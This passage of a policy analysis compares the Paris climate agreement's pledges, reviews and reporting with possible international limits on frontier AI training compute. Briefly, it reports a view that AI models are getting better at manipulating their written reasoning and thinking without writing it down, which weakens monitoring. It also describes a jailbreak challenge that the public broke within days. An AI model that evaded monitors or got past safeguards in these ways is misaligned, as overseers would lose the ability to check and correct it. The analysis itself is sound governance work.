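The pledges also fall far short when measured in emissions. Full delivery would bring global emissions in 2035 to between 11 and 15 percent below their 2025 level, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). The most ambitious path that UNEP still considers possible needs a 45 percent cut, with warming peaking at 1.7 to 1.8°C and returning to about 1.5°C by 2100. UNEP's summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), also gives an easier path that keeps warming below 2°C and needs a 24 percent cut. The world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025.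 Even if countries deliver every pledge, including those that poorer countries made conditional on foreign money, emissions in 2035 would exceed the easier path by 6 billion tonnes a year and the most ambitious one by 16 billion.

The first two rows of the table are surprisingly close. If every government kept every near-term promise, the world would be only 0.1 to 0.2°C cooler than if they all carried on with present policies. Weak pledges are therefore a much bigger problem than broken ones. Some countries have even pledged less than they are already on course to do, a milder form of Kyoto's "hot air", so Climate Action Tracker has to replace their targets with its forecasts.

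The outlook has also stopped improving. Climate Action Tracker judges that collective action has stalled for five years, as backsliding in some countries cancels progress in others. In 2025 UNEP expected warming of 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries fully delivered their pledges, as Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections* reported. The US withdrawal can explain only part of the rise in projected warming since then, because Climate Action Tracker estimates that removing US targets adds 0.06 to 0.07°C.

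### The treaty's effect and the price of solar power

Projections made around the time of Paris were higher than the present 2.8°C, but sources differ on how much higher. UNEP's 2025 report put the earlier figure at 3 to 3.5°C. Kizhakedath (2026), in *UNEP Emissions Gap Report 2026*, gives about 4°C, and e-mc2.gr's *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* cites warnings of as much as 5°C, the upper end of what scientists feared. The first two estimates imply an improvement of 0.2 to 1.2°C.

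The treaty may not deserve all the credit. UNEP claimed in 2025 that the agreement had played a key role in lowering the projections and in the growth of renewable energy, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). Bill Hare, who runs the research institute Climate Analytics, claimed more modestly that it had helped to steer national policies and public expectations.

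But solar panels were getting cheaper long before 2015. German subsidies created a large market for them in the 2000s, and competition among Chinese factories to supply it then drove the price down. Since Paris, solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and countries would have built much of this capacity without a treaty because it was cheap. Cheap solar power also makes it easier to promise deeper emissions cuts, so a stronger pledge may result from falling prices.

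Economists could test Kyoto's effect by comparing countries with and without targets, but that test hardly works for Paris because almost every country joined. Emissions growth slowed from 1.7 percent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 percent a year since 2016, but cheaper renewables and slower growth in Chinese heavy industry would produce the same pattern. Paris probably contributed to the slowdown, though probably less than those other factors. Its influence is most plausible for long-term targets, most of which governments adopted after 2015. Those targets account for the difference between 2.6 and 2.1°C of warming in Climate Action Tracker's projections, but governments have yet to meet them.

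As renewables got cheaper, climate pledges became less costly to keep each year and stronger ones became easier to write. Frontier AI has no counterpart to this. Cheaper chips and better training methods make limits on AI easier to break every year, so countries that made a weak first pledge on AI could not hope for the help from the market that was possible with emissions.

### Pledge and review in the laboratory

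Experiments can provide the comparison that the real treaty lacks. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, adapted their earlier threshold game to the Paris design. They put 195 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of five. Each student had five chips worth €0.10 and fifteen worth €1, and every chip contributed to the common pool paid each member €0.05. If a group contributed 50 chips or fewer, each member was certain to lose €20. Each chip above 50 cut the chance of that loss by two percentage points, to zero at 100.

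Contributing a €1 chip above the fiftieth therefore returned €0.45 to its owner, €0.05 from the pool and €0.40 from the lower risk. The group as a whole gained €1.25 but the owner lost €0.55, so a student who thought only of money would keep every chip.

The groups first voted on a collective target. Each member then pledged a contribution, and the members contributed in two rounds. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. In three of the four versions of the game, the students also graded one another on the German school scale of 1 to 6, either after the pledges, between the two rounds of contributions, or at the end. The grades did not affect payouts.

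Review led the students to set higher targets and pledges but hardly changed their contributions. Without it, they proposed a group target of 79 chips on average. When grading came after the pledges or at the end, proposals were about 13 chips higher, and pledges rose too. Only grading at the end raised contributions noticeably, by 19 percent, and that difference narrowly missed the usual standards of statistical significance. If the effect was real, it cut the average risk of disaster from 84 percent to 62 percent, which is still high.

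In every version of the game, the average target was higher than the average pledge, which was higher than the average contribution. Students graded one another on their pledges until they could see contributions, then marked down people who had promised a lot and given little. At the end of the game, they gave their own conduct an average grade of 2.4, while their peers gave them 3.6 (lower is better). Groups nearly always failed when one or two members gave almost nothing in the first round, partly because the others then cut their own contributions.

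Later experiments had mostly similar results. Koch and Lange (2026), in *Making and breaking promises*, found that review raised pledges without necessarily raising cooperation. When players did not know what their promises would cost, review helped only groups whose members had similar costs. Graders looked at how much a player gave and tended to ignore what it cost that player to give. Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025), in *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, let groups vote on emission pledges, with fines for breaking them in some versions. Most participants joined and kept their pledges, but the pledges were too small to reduce emissions. The fines did not help because hardly anyone broke a pledge. UNEP's real-world figures show much the same pattern.

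Some laboratory versions of pledge and review improved cooperation, apparently because a pledge lets people who are willing to cooperate test their partners without risk. But in *(Un)Trustworthy pledges and cooperation in social dilemmas*, Goeschl and Soldà (2024) grouped two players with a third who was known to be either more or less trustworthy, and only the more trustworthy ones could win cooperation by pledging. Washington and Beijing would start with little trust in each other, so their pledges might not win cooperation.

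### One commitment for everyone

Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, tested whether the problem is that each player chooses a separate number. Groups of four students in Munich had three minutes to negotiate how much to invest in a common project. Members of each group had different budgets and different stakes in the project. Some groups used the Paris method, in which each member named a contribution. Others tried to agree unanimously on a package that set a separate contribution for each member, much as the Kyoto negotiators had attempted. In the remaining groups, each member proposed one minimum for everybody, and the lowest proposal applied to all who had joined the talks.

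Under the third rule, the member with the lowest proposal can oblige the others to invest more by raising it. Suppose one member proposes a minimum of 10 and the other three propose 20. If that member moves up to 20, all four must invest 20, so the member invests 10 more and the other three together invest 30 more. Under the Paris method, the same move obliges nobody else to do anything. The third rule also prevents others from exploiting a generous proposal, because no one has to invest more than the lowest proposal.

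The table gives the average investment as a share of what would have been best for the group:

| What the group negotiated | If agreements were binding | If they were not |
|---|---|---|
| A separate pledge from each member | 45% | 34% |
| A tailored package | 48% | 34% |
| One minimum for all | 83% | 52% |

A common minimum that members were free to break did better than individual pledges that they had to keep. Without enforcement, members who set their own pledges promised 65 percent and invested 34 percent. Between 82 and 88 percent of players joined the talks under each of the binding rules, so the common minimum did not deter players from joining. The tailored package did badly mainly because 57 percent of those negotiations ended without a deal. When Schmidt and Ockenfels gave all four players identical budgets and stakes, the package worked about as well as the common minimum because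 an equal split was the obvious answer, but individual pledges still did worst.

Schmidt and Ockenfels warn that among 192 countries the least willing one would set the minimum for all, and they suggest starting with a small club. This matters less for frontier AI, where two states could make up most of the first club. However, the students in their experiment were dividing a few euros and could not use what they kept to build a weapon, as a state might.

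### Proposals to copy Paris for AI

The phrase "a Paris Agreement for AI" appears more often in speeches and opinion articles than in draft treaties, and the detailed proposals borrow only parts of the climate design. In *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), Duncan Cass-Beggs, Stephen Clare and colleagues at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposed an AI treaty modelled on the UNFCCC, in which governments would first agree on broad aims and then add protocols on particular risks. They argued that states can endorse general aims while still disagreeing on details, and that a smaller group could move quickly on an urgent protocol.

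OpenAI's version is closer in spirit to Paris. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, promised that the company would press for "compatible international approaches" to measuring capabilities, managing risk and deciding when development should slow or stop, even if that meant slower progress in capabilities. Like NDCs, compatible approaches let each country keep its own rules, provided that others can compare them. Lehane's reasons for going beyond national law were that models and expertise move across borders and that a failure in one country could do damage far outside it.

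Self-set limits would also be easier for the United States to adopt politically. Trump opposes global regulation of AI, and a treaty that bound the country to a number would need approval from two-thirds of the Senate. A limit that the United States set for itself would avoid both obstacles, as Obama's climate pledge did. But a president could also undo it as easily, because leaving wouldn't require the Senate either.

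In the same article, Lehane calls for mandatory federal requirements as well as voluntary standards, and concedes that the leading laboratories now largely write their own rules for the most serious risks. OpenAI proposes to start building industry standards immediately, with or without government support, with legislation to follow.

### The AI pledges that already exist

AI companies have been making Paris-style pledges since May 2024, when sixteen of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and one Chinese company, Zhipu AI, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework describing what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models' risks below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not do this.

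That last promise goes further than anything in Article 4, because it commits a company to a result. But each company sets its own threshold, chooses the tests and decides whether a model has crossed it. By March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with a published framework, and the others faced no consequences.

Companies can loosen their own frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind, arguing that a pause by one careful developer could let less careful ones take the lead. The two-state race would lead us to expect both changes. A company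 that holds back alone gets the worst payoff, so it makes its restraint depend on what the others do, and without an agreement it does not know what they will do.

Some governments have begun to make these pledges enforceable at home. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Article 4 contains no equivalent duty to carry out a pledge. However, SB 53's fines are small for companies of this size, and developers still write their own frameworks, can make them modest, and can change them if they publish their reasons.

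On 6 September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a case for voluntary restraint in an essay called *An Alien Mind*. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. He wanted auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce those standards, and governments to treat international coordination as a top priority.

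Part of his worry is technical. Developers monitor a model largely by reading the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and Pachocki thinks this is becoming less reliable. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages that developers have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at thinking without writing anything down. If he is right, a company's pledge to stop at a dangerous level depends on a monitoring method that is getting worse.

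OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days before the essay appeared, and on the day of the essay it published figures on the effects of restricting its own work. In August, after finding early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, the company moved the model into more secure computing environments. Over the following week, the chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, but other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity, so total use hardly changed. Economists looked for this kind of leakage under Kyoto, and here it happened inside a single company that had every reason to want the restriction to work. The leakage does not make the restriction pointless, since the aim was to contain one model, but a slowdown that applies only to a named system leaves the chips free to build the next one.

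The newest pledge is the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, which nine governments and nine companies signed on 9 November 2026. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the governments as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and the companies as Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

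The United States and China did not sign, and neither did Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer, although Google, Meta, xAI and Zhipu AI had all signed in Seoul. The signatories include two of the three American companies with the strongest models but neither of the governments that could enforce a limit on them.

The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and share warnings of serious incidents. Developers also promised to be able to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. That ability would help with any later agreement on limits, because a company must be able to stop a training run to comply with a cap. The declaration sets no threshold, deadline or penalty. The signatories agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism for incidents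 would help, and they promised to support independent testing only where appropriate and in line with existing practice.

### Two rivals name their own limits

A pledge that restrained capability might be a compute limit that each state chose for itself. Suppose two rivals can both train models with 10²⁵ operations at little risk, and each can go up to 10²⁹ in four tenfold steps. Each step is worth 2 to the state that takes it, but does an expected harm of 1.5 to each state through the chance of an accident, a theft or a loss of control.

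A state that takes a step gains 2 and loses 1.5, so it comes out 0.5 ahead whatever its rival does. Each state therefore pledges to stop at 10²⁹. Both keep their pledges, and each ends with 4 × (2 − 1.5 − 1.5) = −4. If both had stopped at 10²⁵, each would have ended with 0. If one pledges to stop at 10²⁵, hoping to set an example, and the other doesn't follow, the first ends with −6 and the second with 2.

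In another version, each state proposes one limit for both, and the higher proposal applies. This reverses the rule from Munich, because the least restrictive offer wins. If A made the higher proposal and lowers it by one step, it gives up 2 but avoids two losses of 1.5, because both states now stop a step earlier. A therefore gains 1. If A's proposal was already the lower one, lowering it changes nothing. Proposing 10²⁵ is therefore never worse for either state than proposing more.

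The result depends on how much a state wants the stronger model:

| Value of each step to the state that takes it | Limit it names for itself | Limit it proposes for both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 10²⁹ | 10²⁵ |
| 3.5 | 10²⁹ | 10²⁹ |

A self-set limit restrains a state only if a step is worth less to the state than the harm it suffers from that step, here 1.5. A common limit works for steps worth up to twice that harm, because each state restrains itself in return for its rival's restraint. Pachocki's appeal can succeed among laboratories in the first row, which should want to slow down anyway. Governments in the second row need a common limit. For a government in the third row, neither design is enough, and someone would have to change its mind about the danger or about what it would lose by racing.

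States are also tempted to cheat on a common limit. A state that secretly goes to 10²⁹ while its rival stays at 10²⁵ gains 2, so the penalty must be greater than 2. If inspectors can catch and stop it after the first step, it gains only 0.5, so a much smaller penalty is enough.

### Self-set limits under the five tests

Weak pledges do limited damage in the climate regime, where the treaty has survived even though 124 countries increased their emissions over the past decade. In the two-state example, one generous limit takes the other state from 0 to −6, and no third party can make up the difference. Tolerating weak pledges helps keep the Paris Agreement together, but it would cause an agreement between AI rivals to fail.

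The Paris Agreement attracted more members by giving up binding targets. A frontier AI agreement needs far fewer states, so the same concession would gain it little, at least at its core. Self-written pledges might well be enough to bring in countries without frontier developers, since those countries would not have to accept a painful limit, only refuse to host training runs that others have banned.

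Outsiders also need to be able to compare pledges. Barrett and Dannenberg pointed out that the first Paris pledges used different measures (total emissions, emissions per unit of output, or emissions relative to a forecast), which made it hard to tell whether similar countries were making similar sacrifices. Company safety frameworks have the same defect, since each uses its own risk levels and tests. Pledged limits on compute would be easy to compare, but checking them would require the same inspectors inside data centres as a binding cap.

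Speed is the only clear advantage of self-set pledges. The sixteen companies in Seoul made their pledges at a single summit, and a government could announce a compute limit without waiting for ratification. But it could withdraw the limit just as quickly, and a rival who knows this will give the announcement less weight.

Under the Paris Agreement, a weak first pledge is tolerable because a country can follow it with a stronger one. But if two AI rivals pledge to cap training runs at 10²⁹ operations this year and agree to lower the cap to 10²⁵ five years later, both keep the models they trained in between.

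## The five-year review and the rule that pledges must grow stronger

The negotiators in Paris expected the first pledges to be weak and counted on later rounds to strengthen them. An AI agreement would also need a way to revise its limits, because the first ones would soon be out of date. The first full Paris cycle is now complete.

### How the cycle works

The global stocktake comes first. In it, governments assess their collective progress on emissions, adaptation and finance, without grading individual countries. The first stocktake took about two years. Governments and scientific bodies sent in reports, experts and negotiators met three times to discuss them, and ministers adopted the conclusions at the COP28 conference in Dubai in December 2023. The next stocktake ends in late 2028.

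New NDCs are due for the conference two years after each stocktake. Governments are supposed to file them nine to twelve months before that conference, so that others have time to read them. The pledges that responded to the 2023 Dubai stocktake were therefore due by 10 February 2025. They set targets for 2035, so the stocktake's results will show twelve years after it took place.

Under Article 4.3, each new NDC "will represent a progression beyond" the Party's current one and reflect its "highest possible ambition". Nobody rules on whether it does, and no UN body can reject an NDC that falls short. In 2020 Brazil repeated its earlier promise to cut emissions 43 percent below 2005 levels by 2030. But it had revised its estimate of 2005 emissions upwards, so the same percentage allowed it roughly 400 million more tonnes in 2030. Brazil restored the original limit in 2023, after a change of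 government.

Between rounds, Article 4.11 allows a Party to adjust its NDC at any time "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition", but it has no wording on weakening one. In 2017 Trump's advisers argued over whether the clause prevented the United States from lowering Obama's target. Susan Biniaz, a State Department lawyer who had helped negotiate the agreement, said it did not. Governments seldom use the clause to strengthen their targets. In 2021 COP26 asked every Party to revisit its 2030 target within a year, but only 24 new or updated NDCs had arrived by late September 2022.

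### The first full turn

In Dubai, governments called for tripling the world's renewable power capacity by 2030, improving energy efficiency faster and transitioning away from fossil fuels. They then had fourteen months to turn these goals into national pledges.

Thirteen of the 195 Parties met the February 2025 deadline. The largest was the United States, which had made its pledge in the last weeks of the Biden administration. Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from the agreement three weeks before the deadline. The other 182 Parties faced no penalty for missing it.

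Published counts of the later filings differ. For September 2025, Balkan Green Energy News reports UNEP's figure of 64 countries with 63 percent of global emissions, while Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, gives 57. The counts probably differ because UNEP included countries, such as China, that had announced a 2035 target but not filed it. UNEP also counted 13 countries, with less than 1 percent of emissions, that had updated their reduction targets, presumably those for 2030. These are not the 13 countries that filed on time.

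By August 2026, 154 countries had filed, according to an AFP report in Muser Press, *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026). Two drafts of UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), which governments were negotiating at COP31 in Antalya, put the count at 163 by 9 November and 167 by 18 November. UNEP's October 2026 summary, reprinted by Desdemona Despair, gives a lower figure of "around two thirds of all countries", or about 130, possibly because UNEP closed its count earlier in the year or left out plans without a usable 2035 target. As of 18 November, 27 of the 194 remaining Parties had still not filed, 21 months after the deadline.

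The Antalya drafts never became a decision. The EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the text in the final hours, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). The wording on late pledges had already softened. In UNFCCC's draft of 16 November, governments would have urged latecomers to file pledges "demonstrating progression and highest possible ambition". In the draft three days later, they would have asked only that latecomers file as soon as possible.

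The UN climate secretariat estimated that the new pledges would cut emissions 6 percent by 2035, or 9 percent if countries also meet their conditional targets, while UNEP estimated 11 to 15 percent. The estimates differ partly because the secretariat measured from 2019 and UNEP from 2025, when emissions were higher, so the same total in 2035 is a larger cut in UNEP's figures. Each body also had to make assumptions about countries that had not filed plans, since the 154 plans cover only 71 percent of emissions. A year earlier, the secretariat estimated a 10 percent cut, but it had to model many missing pledges and still counted the United States. Holding warming below 2°C would take a cut of 37 percent from 2019 levels.

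The round hardly changed projected warming. Between its 2024 and 2025 reports, UNEP lowered its projection for fully delivered pledges by 0.3°C. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) attributed 0.1°C of that drop to changes in method and projected that the American withdrawal would cancel another 0.1°C, which leaves about 0.1°C for the new pledges. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), published after the round closed, found no change in its estimate for 2030 and 2035 targets. Every five years of emissions at current levels adds around 0.1°C to peak warming, according to Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*, so the round lowered projected warming by at most about as much as five more years of current emissions would raise it.

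The pledges did improve in other ways. NDC Partnership's *How Countries Strengthened Their NDCs in the 2025 Cycle* reviews 54 new pledges from members of the partnership, a coalition that helps developing countries write their pledges, and finds the strongest gains in how governments prepared their plans. Rwanda, for example, reviewed how it had carried out its previous pledge and then divided responsibility among five agencies. Nearly all the countries improved their technical modelling, though few included a cost-benefit analysis. The partnership was judging work it supports, but the finding is plausible. Regular deadlines seem to make governments better at planning without making them much more willing to cut emissions.

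### Five years at AI's pace

If governments had reviewed AI on the Paris Agreement's schedule, the first review would have ended in December 2023, nine months after GPT-4's release, and the second would still be two years away.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it would grow 3,125-fold in five years. Epoch AI's range of fourfold to sixfold a year would give a multiple of between about 1,000 and 7,800. The table also lists the other trends that a review would have to follow, including the threefold yearly gain from better training methods that Scher and colleagues cite.

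| What is growing | Each year | Over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Global greenhouse gas emissions | 0.8% | 4% |
| Computing power that a dollar of AI chips buys | 1.49× | 7× |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 98× |
| Capability gain from better training methods, expressed as extra compute | 3× | 243× |
| Compute in frontier training runs | 5× | 3,125× |

Growth in training compute may slow. Part of the growth comes from longer training runs, whose length has been increasing about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI expects runs to reach nine months by around 2027, after which longer ones would make little economic sense. If developers didn't compensate with more chips, compute growth would fall to about 3.6-fold a year, which is still nearly 600-fold over five years.

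Test results have moved as fast as inputs such as compute. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that can take a specialist days to solve. The best model scored 6.3 percent in July 2025 (Wolf, 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*), and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026 (noze, *GPT-6 Astra*). The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected twelve of the problems and removed seven in June 2026. But nineteen faulty problems out of fifty cannot account for a jump of more than ninety points. Within fourteen months, a test that nearly every model failed had become too easy to distinguish between the best ones.

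### When each round gets harder

Falling prices help the Paris ratchet because governments that want to do more can do so more cheaply over time. *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* (Stiell, 2026), a statement by the head of the UN climate secretariat, reports that more than 90 percent of new renewable power projects now generate electricity more cheaply than their fossil-fuel equivalents. Cheap technology doesn't guarantee stronger pledges, however. Climate Action Tracker says the United States, Canada and New Zealand are rolling back climate policy at a "staggering" rate.

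An AI limit, by contrast, would probably get harder to keep over time, because the system it forbids becomes more valuable and the companies it restrains have more to lose each year. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

The example of the two rivals choosing compute limits shows how this could undo an agreement. Each step up did 1.5 of expected harm to each state, and both preferred a common limit as long as a step was worth less than 3 to the state that took it. If that value starts at 2 and grows by 15 percent a year while the expected harm stays the same, it reaches 3.04 after three years. Both states would then rather race, and a review in the fifth year would come two years too late. If the expected harm also grew by 15 percent a year, the limit would hold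 indefinitely.

A lot therefore depends on whether governments' fear of stronger systems grows as fast as their desire for them. It might, because more useful models can generally do more damage, and a serious accident could suddenly raise the perceived harm. But companies see the value of a stronger model in their accounts every quarter, while the harm remains a matter of expert opinion until something goes wrong.

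The Paris rule also depends on everyone knowing which direction is progress, but an AI limit may have to move both ways. Members would lower a compute cap as training methods improved, and raise it if researchers learned to build stronger systems safely. States would be reluctant to sign an agreement whose limits could only tighten.

### Conditions for loosening a limit

In a paper for a technical governance workshop in July 2026, Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, described how an AI agreement might loosen. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China cap the compute for any one training run, and that no signatory can switch off another's data centres, so the main consequence of breaking the agreement is a damaged reputation. The cap would rise a little each time the signatories met a relaxation condition, and a large enough increase would effectively end the agreement.

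Finke reviewed nuclear, naval, biological and environmental agreements, including Paris, and found none that specifies what would count as having achieved its purpose. They mostly deal with states that want to leave before that purpose is achieved.

Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria. Accuracy asks whether the condition would be met only once the danger had really been dealt with, even when companies with money at stake are trying to meet it by any means available. Verifiability asks whether all signatories could agree that it had been met. Preservation of sovereignty concerns whether a state keeps a plausible way out if its own view of the risks changes, and precedent concerns whether similar conditions have worked before. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, on the assumption that signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared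 nuclear war in the 1960s. Finke's grades are:

| Limit loosens when | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition is set | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed term runs out | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events lead a state to withdraw | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
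| States create a joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety research and public preparedness have advanced enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A condition that members write later is met | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Only progress in safety and preparedness scores high on accuracy, but nobody knows how to define enough progress. Finke discusses a test in which well-paid attackers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers. None of them got it to answer all ten forbidden questions. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If a treaty had made the first result its condition for relaxing the limit, it would have relaxed the limit because of a defence that the public then broke.

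Incidents are easier to count, but a lack of incidents with today's models under a cap wouldn't show that stronger models would be safe. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause an incident on purpose. A fixed term is simplest, but developers can prepare for its end. If sales of AI chips kept growing at their present rate while existing models stayed in use, the chips sold in the last quarter of a five-year term would have about a hundred times the computing power of those sold in the first quarter. On the day the cap lapsed, companies could start training runs far larger than any before.

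Finke recommends a five-year agreement. At the start, the signatories would set up an organisation to draft conditions for relaxing the limits, which would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse, and severe social disruption. If the signatories could not agree on the conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A signatory could leave earlier because of extraordinary events. Finke compares this with the ozone regime, in which governments agreed in 1985 to study the problem and wrote binding limits two years later, in the Montreal Protocol. Unlike the ozone limits, the AI limits would apply from the first day, and only the conditions for relaxing them would be written later.

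This is a sensible way to start when nobody can yet write a good condition. But under Finke's plan the agreement ends unless the signatories act, so a state that wants to race needs only to refuse every draft until the term runs out. If the limit instead stayed until the signatories agreed to relax it, the most cautious state could block any relaxation. A state that expects to want out will probably sign only an agreement that expires by default, and for a cautious state five years of restraint may still be better than none.

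If the cap stayed fixed for five years, better training methods would make it far less restrictive before anyone agreed on the conditions for raising it. Finke's organisation would therefore also need to lower the cap while it works out when to raise it, much as the technical body in Scher and colleagues' draft could.

### Annual meetings, test results and incidents

One way to choose the interval is to decide how much change to allow between reviews. If members want to meet before training compute grows more than tenfold, they have to meet every 17 months at the current growth rate. Counting improvements in training methods as well shortens the interval to about ten months. If everyone obeyed a cap on compute, only the methods would improve, and a review every two years would be enough.

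Annual reviews therefore look about right, and AI already has something like a yearly scientific assessment. The *International AI Safety Report*, which about a hundred experts write under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out first in January 2025 and again in early 2026. By contrast, the UN's climate science panel took eight years to complete its last full assessment. The drawback of frequent reviews is that each one gives companies and reluctant governments another chance to bargain for a higher limit. The failed request of 2021 also shows that a shorter interval achieves little if members are free to ignore it.

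Agreements could also tie reviews to events. Members might have to meet within thirty days whenever any model passed an agreed test of, say, hacking or bioweapons knowledge. One state's result would then give the others early warning. Finke cites an estimate that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, so if an American model gained a dangerous ability, both governments would have about that long to decide what to do before a second country had it too.

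A trigger is only as reliable as the test it uses, though. When Epoch AI revised FrontierMath in June 2026, it had to address errors in 42 percent of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had exclusive access to part of it, an arrangement that no rival government would accept for a treaty test. Results also depend on the version of the test. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, but 39 percent on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities, according to noze. If the trigger were 50 percent, only the original version would trigger a meeting of governments, and each government would favour the version that suited it.

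It is harder to dispute the need for a review after an incident. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments adopted a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents within five months. But a review triggered by an accident comes too late to prevent the first one, and governments may disagree about what counts as an incident. The United States and China have not publicly said what counts for their own incident channel.

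The best arrangement is probably to hold reviews at short, fixed intervals and let triggers prompt extra ones in between. Scheduled reviews will happen even if the tests behind the triggers are bad. Members could also write a falling cap into the agreement, for example one that drops to a third of its level each year to offset better methods, and use the reviews to decide whether to halt the decline. If a review ended without agreement, the limit would then keep tightening as planned, whereas a fixed cap would weaken as methods improved. The Montreal Protocol similarly set phase-out dates, which later meetings brought forward.

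### What changes with two members

Slow reviews do limited damage to the climate, and the Paris Agreement continued when 182 Parties missed the deadline. In an AI agreement between two rivals, a state that was late to a review or withheld its latest results would leave the other guessing what it had built. Under the payoffs in the earlier race, racing is the better choice for a state if it thinks its rival has probably stopped restraining itself.

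Frequent meetings are easier with fewer members, however. The Paris Agreement needs long intervals partly because nearly 200 governments have to prepare for each round, many of them with small ministries and foreign consultants. Two governments with large technical staffs could meet to compare progress every month. They also couldn't use a collective result to obscure their own failures, as Parties to the global stocktake can, since any shortfall would be due to one or the other.

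Measurement would be harder for an AI agreement. The stocktake draws on emissions statistics that governments have compiled in much the same way for decades. An AI review would need inspections to count compute, and it would need tests that both sides trust, which do not yet exist.

Speed is where the five-year calendar fails outright, and a shorter interval or a falling cap could repair most of that.

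If members raise a cap too soon, they can lower it at a review the following month, but they can't recall the models that developers trained in between. This is a strong reason to loosen the cap in small steps, as Finke proposes, and to require more evidence for raising it than for lowering it.

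## Reporting, review and outside checking

A review is only as good as the figures it uses, however often members meet. Under the Paris Agreement, the governments under review supply those figures. This works better for climate than it sounds, because outsiders can calculate most of the same numbers. Reviewers under an AI agreement would have much less independent information to check governments' reports against.

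### What governments file and who reads it

Article 13 of the Paris Agreement, its transparency framework, requires Parties to file a biennial transparency report. The report must include an inventory of the country's greenhouse gas emissions and the information others need to track progress towards its NDC. Developed countries must also report the money, technology and training they give to poorer ones. The 75 Parties that are least developed countries or small island states may file when they choose.

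Technical experts check each country's report against common rules and recommend improvements. They are not allowed to judge whether the country's target is adequate or its policies are appropriate. Other governments can then question the country in a public session, which the treaty calls a "facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress".

Article 15 adds a compliance committee, which must be "transparent, non-adversarial and non-punitive". The committee can open a case by itself when a country fails to file a pledge or a report. It can act on inconsistencies in a report only if they are "significant and persistent" and the country consents. By July 2026 the committee had considered 43 finished expert reviews but had not agreed on criteria for "significant and persistent", according to UNFCCC's *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026).

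### The first round of reports

The first reports were due on 31 December 2024. Moosmann (2025), in *A First Look at Biennial Transparency Reports Under the Paris Agreement*, counted 86 by that date. Of the 120 Parties that had to file on time, 73 did. By July 2026, 105 of the remaining 119 had filed everything required of them. The total reached 140 by mid-November, according to the UNFCCC's draft text from COP31.

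India, the third-largest emitter, was the most important latecomer, submitting its *2024 Biennial Transparency Report* (2026) on 30 April 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. The United States filed its report on time, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. But in April 2025 it failed for the first time to send the UN its annual emissions inventory, which the parent convention requires. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, obtained the inventory through a freedom of information request and published it.

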